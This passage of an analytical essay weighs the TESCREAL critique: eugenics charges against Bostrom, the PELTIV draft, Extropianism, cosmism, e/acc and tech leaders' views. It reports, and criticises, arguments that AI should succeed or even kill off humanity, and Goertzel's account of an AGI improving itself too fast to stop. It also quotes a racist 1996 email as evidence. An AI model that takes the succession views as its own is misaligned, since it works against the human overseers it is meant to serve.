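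His references combine two lines of thought. For superintelligence he cited Vinge, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, a discussion in the Extropians' magazine, and Yudkowsky. For engineered viruses he cited the US National Intelligence Council and a virology journal, and for asteroids he cited specialists on impacts. He used *The End of the World* (1996), by the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, for the general survey of dangers and for the ethics of extinction. His acknowledgements include Hanson and a donor to the Singularity Institute, as well as Leslie and Peter Singer.

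### Ancestors the acronym leaves out

Bostrom dated the first human-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, when some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists who had worked on the bomb started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Ten years later Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking whether people would renounce war or put an end to the human race.

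In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that extinction differs in kind from any number of deaths because it also prevents all future people from existing. He concluded that nobody has the right to run even a small risk of it. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the size of that loss the following year. If the population stays at about five billion, people live a hundred years each, and humanity lasts ten million years, as a successful species might, then 500 trillion (5 × 10^14) people are yet to come. Bostrom later got 10^16 from the same calculation, using a billion people over a billion years, and neither estimate depends on AI, space travel or enhanced bodies.

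The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, contrary to what most people think, because only the second war ends a history that might have gone on for a billion years. Longtermists have repeated the comparison ever since. In a 2003 book, Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He later co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

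Effective altruists' giving has yet another origin, as Torres says in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*. It comes from Singer's 1972 argument that someone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a drowning child has the same reason to give the price of the shoes to save a child starving on another continent. By Torres's own account, longtermism came from a "collision" between the aim of doing the most good and Bostrom's estimates of future population.

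An account that traces today's institutions back only to the Extropians can exaggerate the Extropians' influence, because it leaves out the institutions' other origins. Those other origins don't refute Gebru and Torres's explanation of the AI companies, whose founders did read Kurzweil and work for Goertzel. But they show that people were already concerned about extinction, and had worked out the arithmetic behind longtermism, before the first Extropian magazine appeared.

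### The evidence for the eugenics charge

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Its supporters encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have children and tried to stop others from having them. California sterilised about 20,000 people by force, and Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics* puts the number sterilised by the Nazis at over 400,000. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He hoped humanity would "transcend itself" by taking control of heredity.

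Torres set out the more recent evidence in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig in January 2023. The main evidence is an email about how bluntly people should speak, which Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He said he meant a lower average IQ and did not dislike Black people. He added that most people would hear only hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. Others on the list went further, including one who wanted the races to live apart, though some members objected.

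After learning that someone had been searching the archive, Bostrom published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he rejected it "utterly", said he had apologised within a day of sending it, and said it did not represent his views "then or now". The last point is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he says he believes the sentence. He blamed unequal schooling, nutrition and health care for differences in cognitive skills, and left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to group differences. Torres objects that Bostrom never withdrew the claim, for which there is no good evidence.

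*Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, a post on an effective altruist forum, reported that people on all sides had condemned Bostrom's email, and called his apology one of the worst its writer had ever seen. Oxford investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* takes the opposite view, quoting the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who thought the email's underlying worldview was a worse problem than its style.

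Torres also relies on Bostrom's 2002 paper, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among the possible crunches. "Dysgenic" is the eugenicists' word for a decline in inherited quality. Both of Torres's main Truthdig articles quote Bostrom's passage about how less intellectually talented people might outbreed the rest until we became "a less brainy but more fertile species", but they omit what comes next. Bostrom went on to note that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, that parents would soon be able to choose genes for their children, and that natural evolution was much too slow to matter before other developments made the question moot.

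In the full passage, Bostrom raises the danger in order to set it aside. The passage is therefore poor evidence that he feared it, though better evidence that the idea was familiar in his circle and that it lasted. Torres reports that Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a 2017 chapter, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers deliberately included "nonwhites", who, according to the paper, had lower scores and more children. Scott Alexander has also argued that dysgenic decline is real, but too slow to be a catastrophe.

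The last piece of evidence concerns IQ in effective altruism. Griffes (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, opened a forum discussion of a Vox article by Zoe Cremer, a critic with long experience of the movement. In 2019 someone leaked to Cremer a Centre for Effective Altruism draft that scored conference attendees on their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. It rated integrity, strategic judgement and conscientiousness, but also IQ and whether a person was "value-aligned". An IQ had to be above 120 to earn points, and an average IQ of 100 lost them. Those who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations scored highest.

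The man behind the draft told Cremer that the centre had dropped it. One forum member defended it as the kind of contact database every charity keeps, but another doubted that most charities' databases estimate IQ. A third thought measuring IQ was a stupid idea but said anyone determined to do it should at least use a test.

### Choice, coercion and inheritance

Transhumanists reply that the old eugenics was monstrous because it used force. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, condemns the earlier programmes' coercion and their assumptions about race and class. In his apology, Bostrom said he did not support eugenics in the common sense of the word. He favours giving parents wide choice, including some choices that go beyond preventing disease. Bioethicists sometimes use "eugenics" broadly enough to cover the embryo screening that fertility clinics in Britain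 and the United States already offer, and many people with no interest in transhumanism support eugenics in that sense.

The distinction between a state that sterilises people and a couple who choose an embryo matters, but it doesn't settle everything. Torres thinks the results of the new eugenics would be much like those the old eugenicists wanted. If nine couples in ten choose against the same disability, the number of children born with it falls by 90 per cent without coercion, and the remaining families may find fewer specialists and less sympathy.

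Parental choice isn't always the goal, either. Torres cites a passage in which MacAskill says that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability, or engineering people to be better researchers, could make up for a shrinking population. MacAskill is discussing what could sustain technological progress and doesn't set out a programme, but the benefit he describes is a population's output, which also concerned the old eugenicists.

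Another reply is that people do not inherit the opinions of their intellectual ancestors. Huxley decided in the 1930s, as the Nazis rose, that eugenicists should reject racism. Singer is the ancestor effective altruists are proudest of, but he also co-wrote *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), which argues that it can be right to kill some newborns with severe disabilities. Someone who pays for mosquito nets because of Singer's drowning-child argument has not accepted his argument about newborns.

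Torres does count Singer's book as evidence, but because effective altruists have failed to object to it. This argument concerns present conduct and would be just as strong if Singer had joined the movement last year. At the end of the article, Torres similarly concedes that some effective altruists and longtermists don't hold these views, but says that influential members express, promote "or at least tolerate" them. This serious accusation has to be supported by what living people have said and let pass, and Huxley's presidency is not evidence for it.

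### When an origin counts against a belief

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here means "relating to origin"). For example, atheists use Bayes' theorem, the rationalists' favourite piece of mathematics, without inconsistency despite its religious origins. The theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is the work of a Presbyterian minister, Thomas Bayes. Another minister, Richard Price, published it after Bayes's death and thought it would help to prove the existence of God.

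The effective altruist who invented the mock acronym R9PRESENTATIONALism applied the critics' genealogical method to the critics themselves. This counter-genealogy runs from Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism, through the Romantic reactionaries and a shift from right to left after 1945, to the environmental and anti-globalisation movements of the 1990s. One reader found it hard to believe that secular people who think the Singularity a bit silly were secretly taking sides in an old quarrel over divine purpose. The reply was that critics like Gebru and Torres draw on earlier thinkers who had religious assumptions, whether or not they know it. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Gebru and Torres's engineering argument about testing AGI for safety. Anyone who considers the counter-genealogy irrelevant should hold the eugenic genealogy to the same standard.

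A belief's origin gives us reason to doubt the belief when it reveals a mechanism that operates now and would sustain the belief even if it were false. For example, if I learn that a man is confident in a medicine because the company that makes it pays his salary, I have reason to discount his confidence, because the salary would keep him confident whether or not the medicine worked.

Suppose I give an idea a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learn that a group of experts accepts it. If 80 per cent of them would accept it if it were true, and 20 per cent if it were false, their agreement multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If I then find that 80 per cent of them would accept it either way, their agreement is not evidence for the idea. I should go back to 10 per cent, not to zero, because the arguments for the idea are as good or bad as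 they were before I heard about the experts.

### AI risk

In the network around LessWrong, a few funders pay for much of the research, and newcomers win trust partly by reasoning the way established members do. So when a hundred alignment researchers agree that AI may kill everyone, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each reached that view independently.

The belief itself is less clearly inherited. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to bring superintelligence about sooner, but he gave up that inherited optimism within a few years because he came to think that a badly made superintelligence would be lethal. The ranking of dangers has changed too. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the "bangs", or sudden disasters that would cause extinction. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, a great interest of the Extropians, first and badly programmed superintelligence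 fourth. Ord's 2020 list of risks puts AI first and has no separate entry for nanotechnology.

People outside the movements have also worried about the dangers of AI. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about giving a machine a purpose that is not quite the one we want. Hinton and Bengio had no part in the movements, as Gebru agrees. The movements' history can therefore explain why so many young people took up the subject through effective altruism, but it is not a reason to think the danger is small.

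### Longtermism

The test gives a more mixed result for longtermism. The PELTIV draft would have been a very clear example of a sustaining mechanism if anyone had used it. If an organisation gives its highest scores to people who work on AI and are "value-aligned", and uses those scores to decide whom to cultivate, its most valued members will be increasingly longtermist, whether or not the argument for longtermism is good. Although it was only a draft, it shows what at least one person at the movement's central organisation wanted to select for, and effective altruists who are more involved do lean further towards longtermist causes.

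The pressure didn't prevent all dissent, since Thorstad wrote his criticism of longtermist arithmetic while at the Global Priorities Institute. Conference invitations also had no influence on Sagan's 1983 calculation. The selection is a reason to distrust the movement's consensus about how much the far future should count in practice, because members defer to one another on that question. But it gives no reason to reject the claim that extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, which people can assess without knowing who made it.

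### The prizing of intelligence

The genealogical criticism is strongest on the subject of intelligence. Cremer says that intelligence "plays a dominant role" in effective altruism, and that members introduce one another as smart and treat the cleverest people's time as precious. People chosen partly for their intelligence then choose others in the same way, and their success seems to confirm that intelligence was the right criterion. This cycle could continue indefinitely even if honesty or good judgement mattered more. *Against the smarts fetish*, a criticism from inside the movement, accepts that IQ tests predict a good deal but compares the emphasis on them to a diet so devoted to vitamin C that it neglects the other vitamins.

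Bankman-Fried had learned his ideas from prominent effective altruists, and the clever people around him did not see the fraud coming before FTX collapsed. In a discussion Griffes started, defenders of effective altruism pointed out that large investment firms with far more financial expertise had missed it too. Griffes answered that the investors had been rushing to close deals, while effective altruists had known Bankman-Fried and his staff for years.

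It is harder to show that eugenics sustains the habit of admiring high IQ scores. *Whose Safety?* says that the TESCREAL bundle relies on the first eugenicists' conceptions of IQ, and eugenicists did help to develop the tests. But universities, armies and employers adopted the same tests long ago, and a community of programmers and philosophers could easily have picked up the habit from those institutions. The evidence for a eugenic inheritance is better for the few writers, including Bostrom, who went on to discuss fertility and IQ.

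The argument about AI also does not depend on ranking people. Whether people could control a machine of the kind I. J. Good imagined depends on what the machine could do, and the answer would be the same if IQ tests had never been invented.

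## Extropianism and cosmism today

Too few people now call themselves Extropians or cosmists for anyone to survey them the way Rethink Priorities surveys effective altruists. The E and the C would still belong in the acronym, though, if existential-risk researchers hold views that they took, knowingly or not, from the Extropians or from Goertzel.

### Max More's principles

"Extropy" is a play on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) used it to mean the intelligence, order and vitality of a living thing or an organisation, together with its drive to improve. He meant it as a metaphor, not an actual force. He set out seven principles, and Torres, writing in Truthdig, gives four of them as examples of what the movement passed on to its successors.

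| Principle | What More asked for | Among Torres's examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual progress | More intelligence and wisdom, an open-ended lifespan, growth without fixed limits | Yes |
| Self-transformation | Constant improvement of one's own mind, body and character | Yes |
| Practical optimism | Confidence that leads to action, in place of faith or gloom | No |
| Intelligent technology | Technology that frees people from harmful parts of their biological inheritance | Yes |
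| Open society | Free speech, experiment and decentralised power | No |
| Self-direction | Personal freedom and responsibility, with respect for other people's | No |
| Rational thinking | Questioning and evidence in place of dogma | Yes |

More told readers that they could accept, change or reject each principle separately, because the world "does not need another totalistic dogma". An earlier version, *The Extropian Principles*, had only five, and the last was "Spontaneous Order", a libertarian call for decentralised and voluntary cooperation. By 2003 he had replaced it with "open society" and said he wasn't committed to any particular economic system as an end in itself. He still rejected coercing competent adults, even for the good of the whole, except in self-protection.

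The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission "essentially completed". More and Torres agree that the movement's influence outlasted the institute. More calls the Extropian principles the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism and finds elements of them in every current form of it. Torres says in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* that all the other ideologies in the bundle grew out of the Extropian movement or crucially depended on it. Both have a reason to rate the movement highly, since More founded it and Torres relies on it to justify grouping the ideologies together.

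Of the four principles Torres gives as examples, rational thinking and a belief in progress are much older than the Extropians, and many people who have never heard of More accept both. Self-transformation and open-ended lifespans are more distinctive, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ord all hope for something like them. The three principles missing from Torres's examples gave extropianism its political character, and the best-known former Extropians in existential-risk research have taken opposing positions on those three.

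Max More thought an economy was far too complicated for any panel of experts to understand, let alone direct. By contrast, Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review article with the same title as Bostrom's book, reads Bostrom as wanting to regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small group of government-approved researchers. Goertzel is a hostile reader, but Yudkowsky has gone further and called for a worldwide ban. Neither proposal fits More's description of an "open society", and Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster is hard to reconcile with practical optimism. More did accept that it makes sense to develop powerful technologies carefully, so an Extropian could support safety research but would object to letting a central authority decide for everyone.

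### Goertzel's cosmism and the Russian one

*A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) defines cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, with joy, growth and choice for all sentient beings as its main values. The book opens with ten convictions, including that people will merge with technology, upload their minds, spread to the stars and one day resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Torres quotes these passages, but Goertzel didn't originate most of them. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, posted the first draft of the convictions to the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Prisco explained that "will" expressed an intention, not a prediction.

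Goertzel thought those ten points almost obvious to anyone with the right outlook. His own list has 27 principles, and much of it is unlike anything in the literature on extinction. He thinks everything that exists has some form of awareness, and that the universe as a whole quite likely does too. He describes reality as a network of patterns and treats compassion as one of its basic features. He recommends meditation and thinks psychedelic drugs may help. He says there is no test for being a cosmist, and that perhaps nobody except himself in the early twenty-first century will ever accept the whole list.

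Torres's comparison of cosmism with longtermism is fair about the futures they expect, since both include digital minds and settled galaxies. But longtermists decide what to do based on their ethical theory, and Torres admits that cosmism differs there. Bostrom's arithmetic shows that someone who adds up all future lives will make enormous sacrifices to lower the risk of extinction. Goertzel has three values that he admits may conflict, and no rule for adding them up. He writes that growth always involves risk and that, after a singularity, guarantees of human welfare "are not part of the arrangement". Brennan's comparison, which treats cosmism as almost another word for extropianism, is closer on this point.

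The dates are also evidence against any direct influence on longtermists. Bostrom was already estimating the number of future digital people in 2003, seven years before Goertzel's manifesto. Their views are related because both men drew on the same science fiction and futurist circles, but that does not mean either got his views from the other.

Russian cosmism is a different doctrine from Goertzel's. Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout Orthodox Christian and Moscow librarian, taught that the living had a common duty to their ancestors to resurrect them all by scientific means, and to settle other worlds partly to make room for them. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, whom he influenced, hoped that colonising space would perfect the human race. Goertzel, by contrast, offers uploading to anyone who chooses it and expects many of the minds that matter most to be artificial.

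Torres's encyclopedia entry traces the roots of the TESCREAL movement partly to the Russian cosmists. The evidence for such roots is thin in Goertzel's case. He says his outlook formed between the ages of six and nine, from science fiction and books on Buddhism, and that he picked the word "cosmism" largely "for lack of a better one". His short history of the word, which leans on Wikipedia, mentions Tsiolkovsky but not Fyodorov. His one personal link is to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist he had worked with and considered a cosmist through and through. He dedicated the book to Turchin, though he says they never explicitly discussed cosmism.

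### The word "AGI"

Torres's best argument for keeping cosmism in the acronym is that Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2023 Torres credited Goertzel with coining the term, and later said that Goertzel got it from DeepMind's Shane Legg, a former employee of his. Goertzel writes in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that a book he edited in 2005, which includes a chapter by Yudkowsky, popularised the term. Goertzel has run an annual conference on AGI since 2006.

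So Goertzel clearly belongs in a history of the race to build AGI. It is much less clear that his philosophy does, because people can adopt a word without adopting the outlook of whoever spread it. The astronomer Fred Hoyle coined "big bang" for a theory he rejected, and cosmologists use the phrase without sharing his opinion. Likewise, writing about the dangers of AGI doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether atoms have awareness. To justify including cosmism as an ideology in TESCREAL, Torres would need to show that people at DeepMind or in AI safety got their hopes for the future from Goertzel. The fact that he once employed Legg is only weak evidence of that.

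### Traces in existential-risk research

No one seems to have published a count of how often current papers on extinction cite More or Goertzel. Yudkowsky had an Extropian past, and Bostrom's 2002 paper cited a discussion in the Extropians' magazine. But the Extropy Institute left no successor that studies extinction, and Goertzel's present organisations, such as the AI network SingularityNET, exist mainly to build AGI or steer its development.

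Cosmism's one foothold in the field was Goertzel's time at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In a 2010 essay on the IEET website, he described a smaller role there than Torres's account suggests. In 2008 the institute and his company jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He held the title of Director of Research while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, but he directed no other research there. When the institute decided the project was outside its focus, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

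They parted over extinction. Goertzel called the institute's main belief the "Scary Idea", meaning that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he reconstructed one with four premises:

- a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people;
- human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon go wrong;
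- an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, leaving people little hope of stopping it;
- if that happens without a design known to be safe, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought a proof of safety was probably impossible, because a proof about a mathematical model depends on assumptions about physics and on a precise definition of "friendly". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he feared what people would lose by waiting, and told his critics they would be "killing my grandma" if they held back beneficial AGI over speculative worries.

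The two sides did share a good deal. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, opened a debate with Goertzel by listing their points of agreement (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). Both thought that involuntary death is bad and that technology can prevent it, that people can enhance themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course. The first two are transhumanist beliefs, and the leader of a prominent AI risk organisation took them for granted. This is evidence of shared hopes at the top of the field, but it is weaker evidence about cosmism, because Muehlhauser could have found both beliefs in any transhumanist text.

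### Effective accelerationism

The Extropians' politics and optimism survive most visibly among opponents of existential-risk research. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", first appeared in a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked at Google. The name "e/acc" combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an older set of ideas associated with the philosopher Nick Land, who wants capitalism to speed up until it transforms society.

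Verdon and his allies start from a proposal by the physicist Jeremy England that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that dissipate more of that energy, and that this helps to explain the origin of life. Accelerationists conclude that life serves a purpose of the universe by using energy, and that civilisation should use ever more. They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. They think AGI would be the fastest way up the scale, so they want people to build it quickly and without regulation. They consider the risk of extinction negligible, and think that many AGIs competing in a market would be safer than any government control.

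The argument's weak step is the move from physics to purpose. The fact that matter tends to dissipate energy doesn't mean we should help it do so. A forest fire also dissipates energy, and if dissipation were all that mattered, a lifeless galaxy of burning stars would be a good outcome. Accelerationists therefore also have to claim that consciousness is valuable, and England's theory doesn't support that claim.

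The accelerationists' policy views are close to Max More's. They share his optimism, his preference for decentralised experiment and his distrust of experts who want to control technology. Their foundations differ, because More insisted that extropy was only a metaphor and wrote nothing about a will of the universe. Verdon may have taken his politics from the Extropians, but he could as easily have absorbed them from Silicon Valley's general libertarianism. Either way, the survival of a principle among accelerationists is weak evidence about what researchers who want AI regulated believe.

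### Whether AI should succeed humanity

Some people go further than the accelerationists' official programme and argue that machines should take our place. According to Torres, Verdon would not object. Torres reports that Daniel Faggella argues for a "worthy successor" by analogy with evolution. We don't mourn *Homo erectus*, because something better followed, so we shouldn't mourn ourselves if something better follows us. Faggella adds that people should not force such a successor to share human values. In the same article, Torres says a former xAI employee holds that nobody should resist even if the machines kill everyone to take our place.

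The analogy leaves out how the change happens. Populations of early humans changed or disappeared over many thousands of years, and nobody decided for them that they should go. We also approve of what followed *Homo erectus* by our own standards, and we are the ones who benefited. Faggella's last point raises another difficulty. If people judge a successor's worth by human standards, its values matter a great deal, and someone has to make sure of them before it takes over. If they don't judge it that way, it is unclear what "worthy" means.

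Cosmists have discussed succession for longer than accelerationists have. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis used "Cosmist" for people who would build godlike machines even though the fate of one species might then seem insignificant. He predicted a world war between them and "Terrans", who want human beings to remain dominant. Kurzweil replied that the side with advanced technology would win quickly. The organisers of a conversation between de Garis and Goertzel asked in a notice, Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026), whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species.

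Goertzel's position is milder. He wants people to transform themselves by choice, and says abolishing humanity by force would violate one of his three values. He would like the ordinary human race to continue for as long as anyone wants to belong to it. But when he imagines having to choose between a static, fascist world run by humans and a joyful, free world without them, he chooses the second.

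Yudkowsky has said something very similar, that if nothing else worked he would trade humanity for superintelligences who cared about each other, though neither man thinks that anyone faces such a choice now. Torres adds that Yudkowsky isn't worried about posthumans replacing us so long as they are "better". This is probably the best support for Torres's decision to group cosmists with people who warn about extinction, because two opponents rank the same imaginary futures in the same order.

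Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree with Goertzel about the machines people are likely to build. They hold that intelligence and values are independent, so a brilliant mind could still want something worthless. On that view, the usual arguments for letting machines succeed humanity fail even for someone who doesn't care about the human species as such, because the successor might contain nothing that anyone would call good. When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel answered that intelligence and values are independent only in theory. He wrote that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that developers will not pick minds at random but will raise "mind children" that start from some version of human values.

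The comparison with mammals is weak, since mammals raise their young and many live in groups, which could explain their compassion even if intelligence played no part. Goertzel was also less sure in 2010, writing that nobody yet understood how intelligence and empathy were related. His point about random minds is better, because developers do train their systems on human writing. But one reader of his reply pointed out that he had overstated the book's claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares limit their warning to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

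Haggstrom's demand for public consent would apply even if the successors were certain to be wonderful. Goertzel accepts the principle for individuals, since he wouldn't force anyone to become posthuman, but he doesn't extend it to the risk of developing AGI. He wants developers to go ahead carefully and openly, and expects humanity to decide on the later steps together once it has studied early AGIs. By then, everyone would already have been exposed to some danger. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira presents Goertzel's position as a case for "decentralized acceleration".

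These replies come from a few prominent writers, so they can't show how most people who study extinction feel about successors. They show that the leading critics of AI companies reject a takeover by whatever mind happens to emerge, which accelerationists would accept. A creed that covered both camps would have to be about the very distant future and include almost nothing about what to do now.

### The two letters

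Extropianism, the E in "TESCREAL", has influenced existential-risk researchers mostly without their noticing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky got their hope for much longer lives and greatly improved minds partly from the Extropians, and readers of their books may share that hope without having heard of Max More. More's politics are nearly absent from the field but active among accelerationists.

The "cosmism" in TESCREAL is harder to defend. Fyodorov's cosmism is absent from existential-risk research, apart from a general likeness. Goertzel still promotes his own version through his writing and organisations, but he has spent more than fifteen years arguing against the researchers the label is supposed to describe. The ideas longtermists share with him were in Bostrom's work before his manifesto appeared, and "transhumanism" and "longtermism" already cover them.

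## Technology billionaires, laboratory leaders and working researchers

Many of the people Torres quotes are far more powerful than Max More and Ben Goertzel, who have always had small followings. Several own or run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Their hopes for AI matter even if no scientist shares them, because those hopes affect what the companies build. But they are evidence about what existential-risk researchers believe only if the TESCREAL label fits these men and some connection makes it likely that researchers think as they do.

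The table sorts six of them by their public statements, and by their actions where the two conflict. Some of the executives' statements may be salesmanship aimed at investors, regulators and recruits.

| Person | Ideas he has endorsed | Ideas he has rejected or acted against |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Longtermism, some transhumanism, some singularitarianism | Effective altruism's work on poverty, very long lives |
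| Marc Andreessen | Singularitarianism, much of extropianism | The study of existential risk, and with it longtermists' main project |
| Peter Thiel | Transhumanism, early extropian politics | The rationalists' warnings about AI |
| Sam Altman | Transhumanism, singularitarianism, a little longtermism | Effective altruism |
| Demis Hassabis | A mild singularitarianism, settling the galaxy | None that he has named |
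| Dario Amodei | Effective altruism in his youth, some transhumanism | A sudden singularity, talk of uploads and space |

### Six men in their own words

In his best-known endorsement, a tweet from August 2022, Musk called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* "worth reading" and "a close match for my philosophy", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy*. The book is about longtermism, although The Conversation treated the tweet as a claim about effective altruism and tried to measure how well Musk fits that movement. Musk keeps returning to longtermism. Truthdig reports that he shared one of Bostrom's founding papers on the subject with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", and that he has spoken of "maximizing cumulative civilizational net happiness over time".

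Musk fits transhumanism less well. His company Neuralink makes brain implants, and its stated aim is to merge people's brains with AI. Yet he told an interviewer in 2022 that we shouldn't try to make people live for a very long time, because most people never change their minds and society would stagnate. His conduct fits effective altruism worst. In 2025, while running a cost-cutting team for President Trump, he boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". USAID was the main American foreign aid agency, and it paid to treat the diseases that the first effective altruists gave money to fight.

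Musk also profits from the expectation of AGI. Maréchal (2026) points out in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June 2026 depended heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. She argues that this claim rests on a set of beliefs that used to be fringe, and that the public now treats their conclusions as settled while the stranger tenets go unmentioned. She may be right about the public, but a share prospectus is poor evidence of what Musk believes, since he had a great deal to gain from the claim. His 2022 remarks about longtermism are better evidence, because he wasn't using them to sell anything.

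Andreessen is the only person on the list who has called himself a TESCREAList, though he may have been joking. In October 2023, some months after putting the word in his profile, he set out his beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He cites Kurzweil's law that technological advances speed up further advances, and he expects an "intelligence takeoff". Like More, he praises markets for using scattered knowledge that no planner could collect. He wants people to transform themselves systematically so that they can advance technology, although his example is technical education. He imagines 50 billion people on Earth and far more on other planets.

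That vision is close to the one Torres attributes to the whole bundle, but parts of the manifesto don't fit it. Andreessen writes that he and his allies "are not Utopians" and don't believe in apocalypse either. He says people will always be the masters of technology, so judging by this text, he doesn't meet Torres's stricter test of believing that people ought to create posthumans. He also argues for speed without using the longtermists' arithmetic. He says slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

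He is the only one of these six who calls himself a TESCREAList, but he is openly hostile to the people the label is supposed to describe. 404 Media quotes his complaint about a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics", the last of which is Gebru's own subject.

Thiel has moved the furthest. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, helped found the Singularity Summit and was an early investor in DeepMind. Part of the attraction was probably political. *'Nerd Reich' Author Exposes What Far-Right Tech Bosses Actually Want* (Thakker, 2026) quotes a 2010 talk in which Thiel recalled that people with his views could never win an election and concluded that technology was an "incredible alternative to politics", a view the early Extropians would have shared.

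By 2025 Thiel was attacking people he had funded. The Washington Post obtained recordings of private lectures in San Francisco in which he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He hasn't given up on transhumanism. In an interview with The New York Times that year, he complained that transhumanists want too little, because they would change the body and leave the soul as it is. When the interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. Torres's charge of extinction neutralism is about this kind of hesitation.

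Altman's writing fits the label better than anyone else's on this list. In a 2015 blog post he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2017 he wrote that merging with machines was probably our best-case scenario, and he titled a 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Truthdig reports that he was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains in the hope of uploading them, and that he put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on rejuvenating the body.

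Even so, Altman has distanced himself from two of the movements. He has questioned the "branding" of longtermism, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that he had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". That November OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed him. He returned within days, and those two members left the board. If the TESCREAL label applies to Altman, it groups him with people he fought for control of the company.

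There is less evidence about Hassabis. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind, and his co-founder Legg had worked for Goertzel. He told Wired in 2025 that if all goes well, AGI will bring radical abundance and people will travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, which is consistent with Goertzel's views. But Hassabis hasn't publicly joined the rationalists or the effective altruists, and he usually talks about AGI as a scientific instrument for curing diseases and understanding physics. Torres's definition by association would include him because of his colleagues and investors, but his own statements fit perhaps two of the seven ideologies in the acronym.

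Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has the closest personal ties to effective altruism and has done the most to distance himself from the other TESCREAL ideologies. He was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on AI's potential benefits, he avoids the term AGI because of its "sci-fi baggage". He predicts that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten and might double the human lifespan, which is a transhumanist hope. But he rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days, because experiments, factories and laws all take time. He dislikes talk of uploaded minds and space travel, and is put off by AI leaders who describe the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also criticizes quasi-religious thinking about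 AI's risks.

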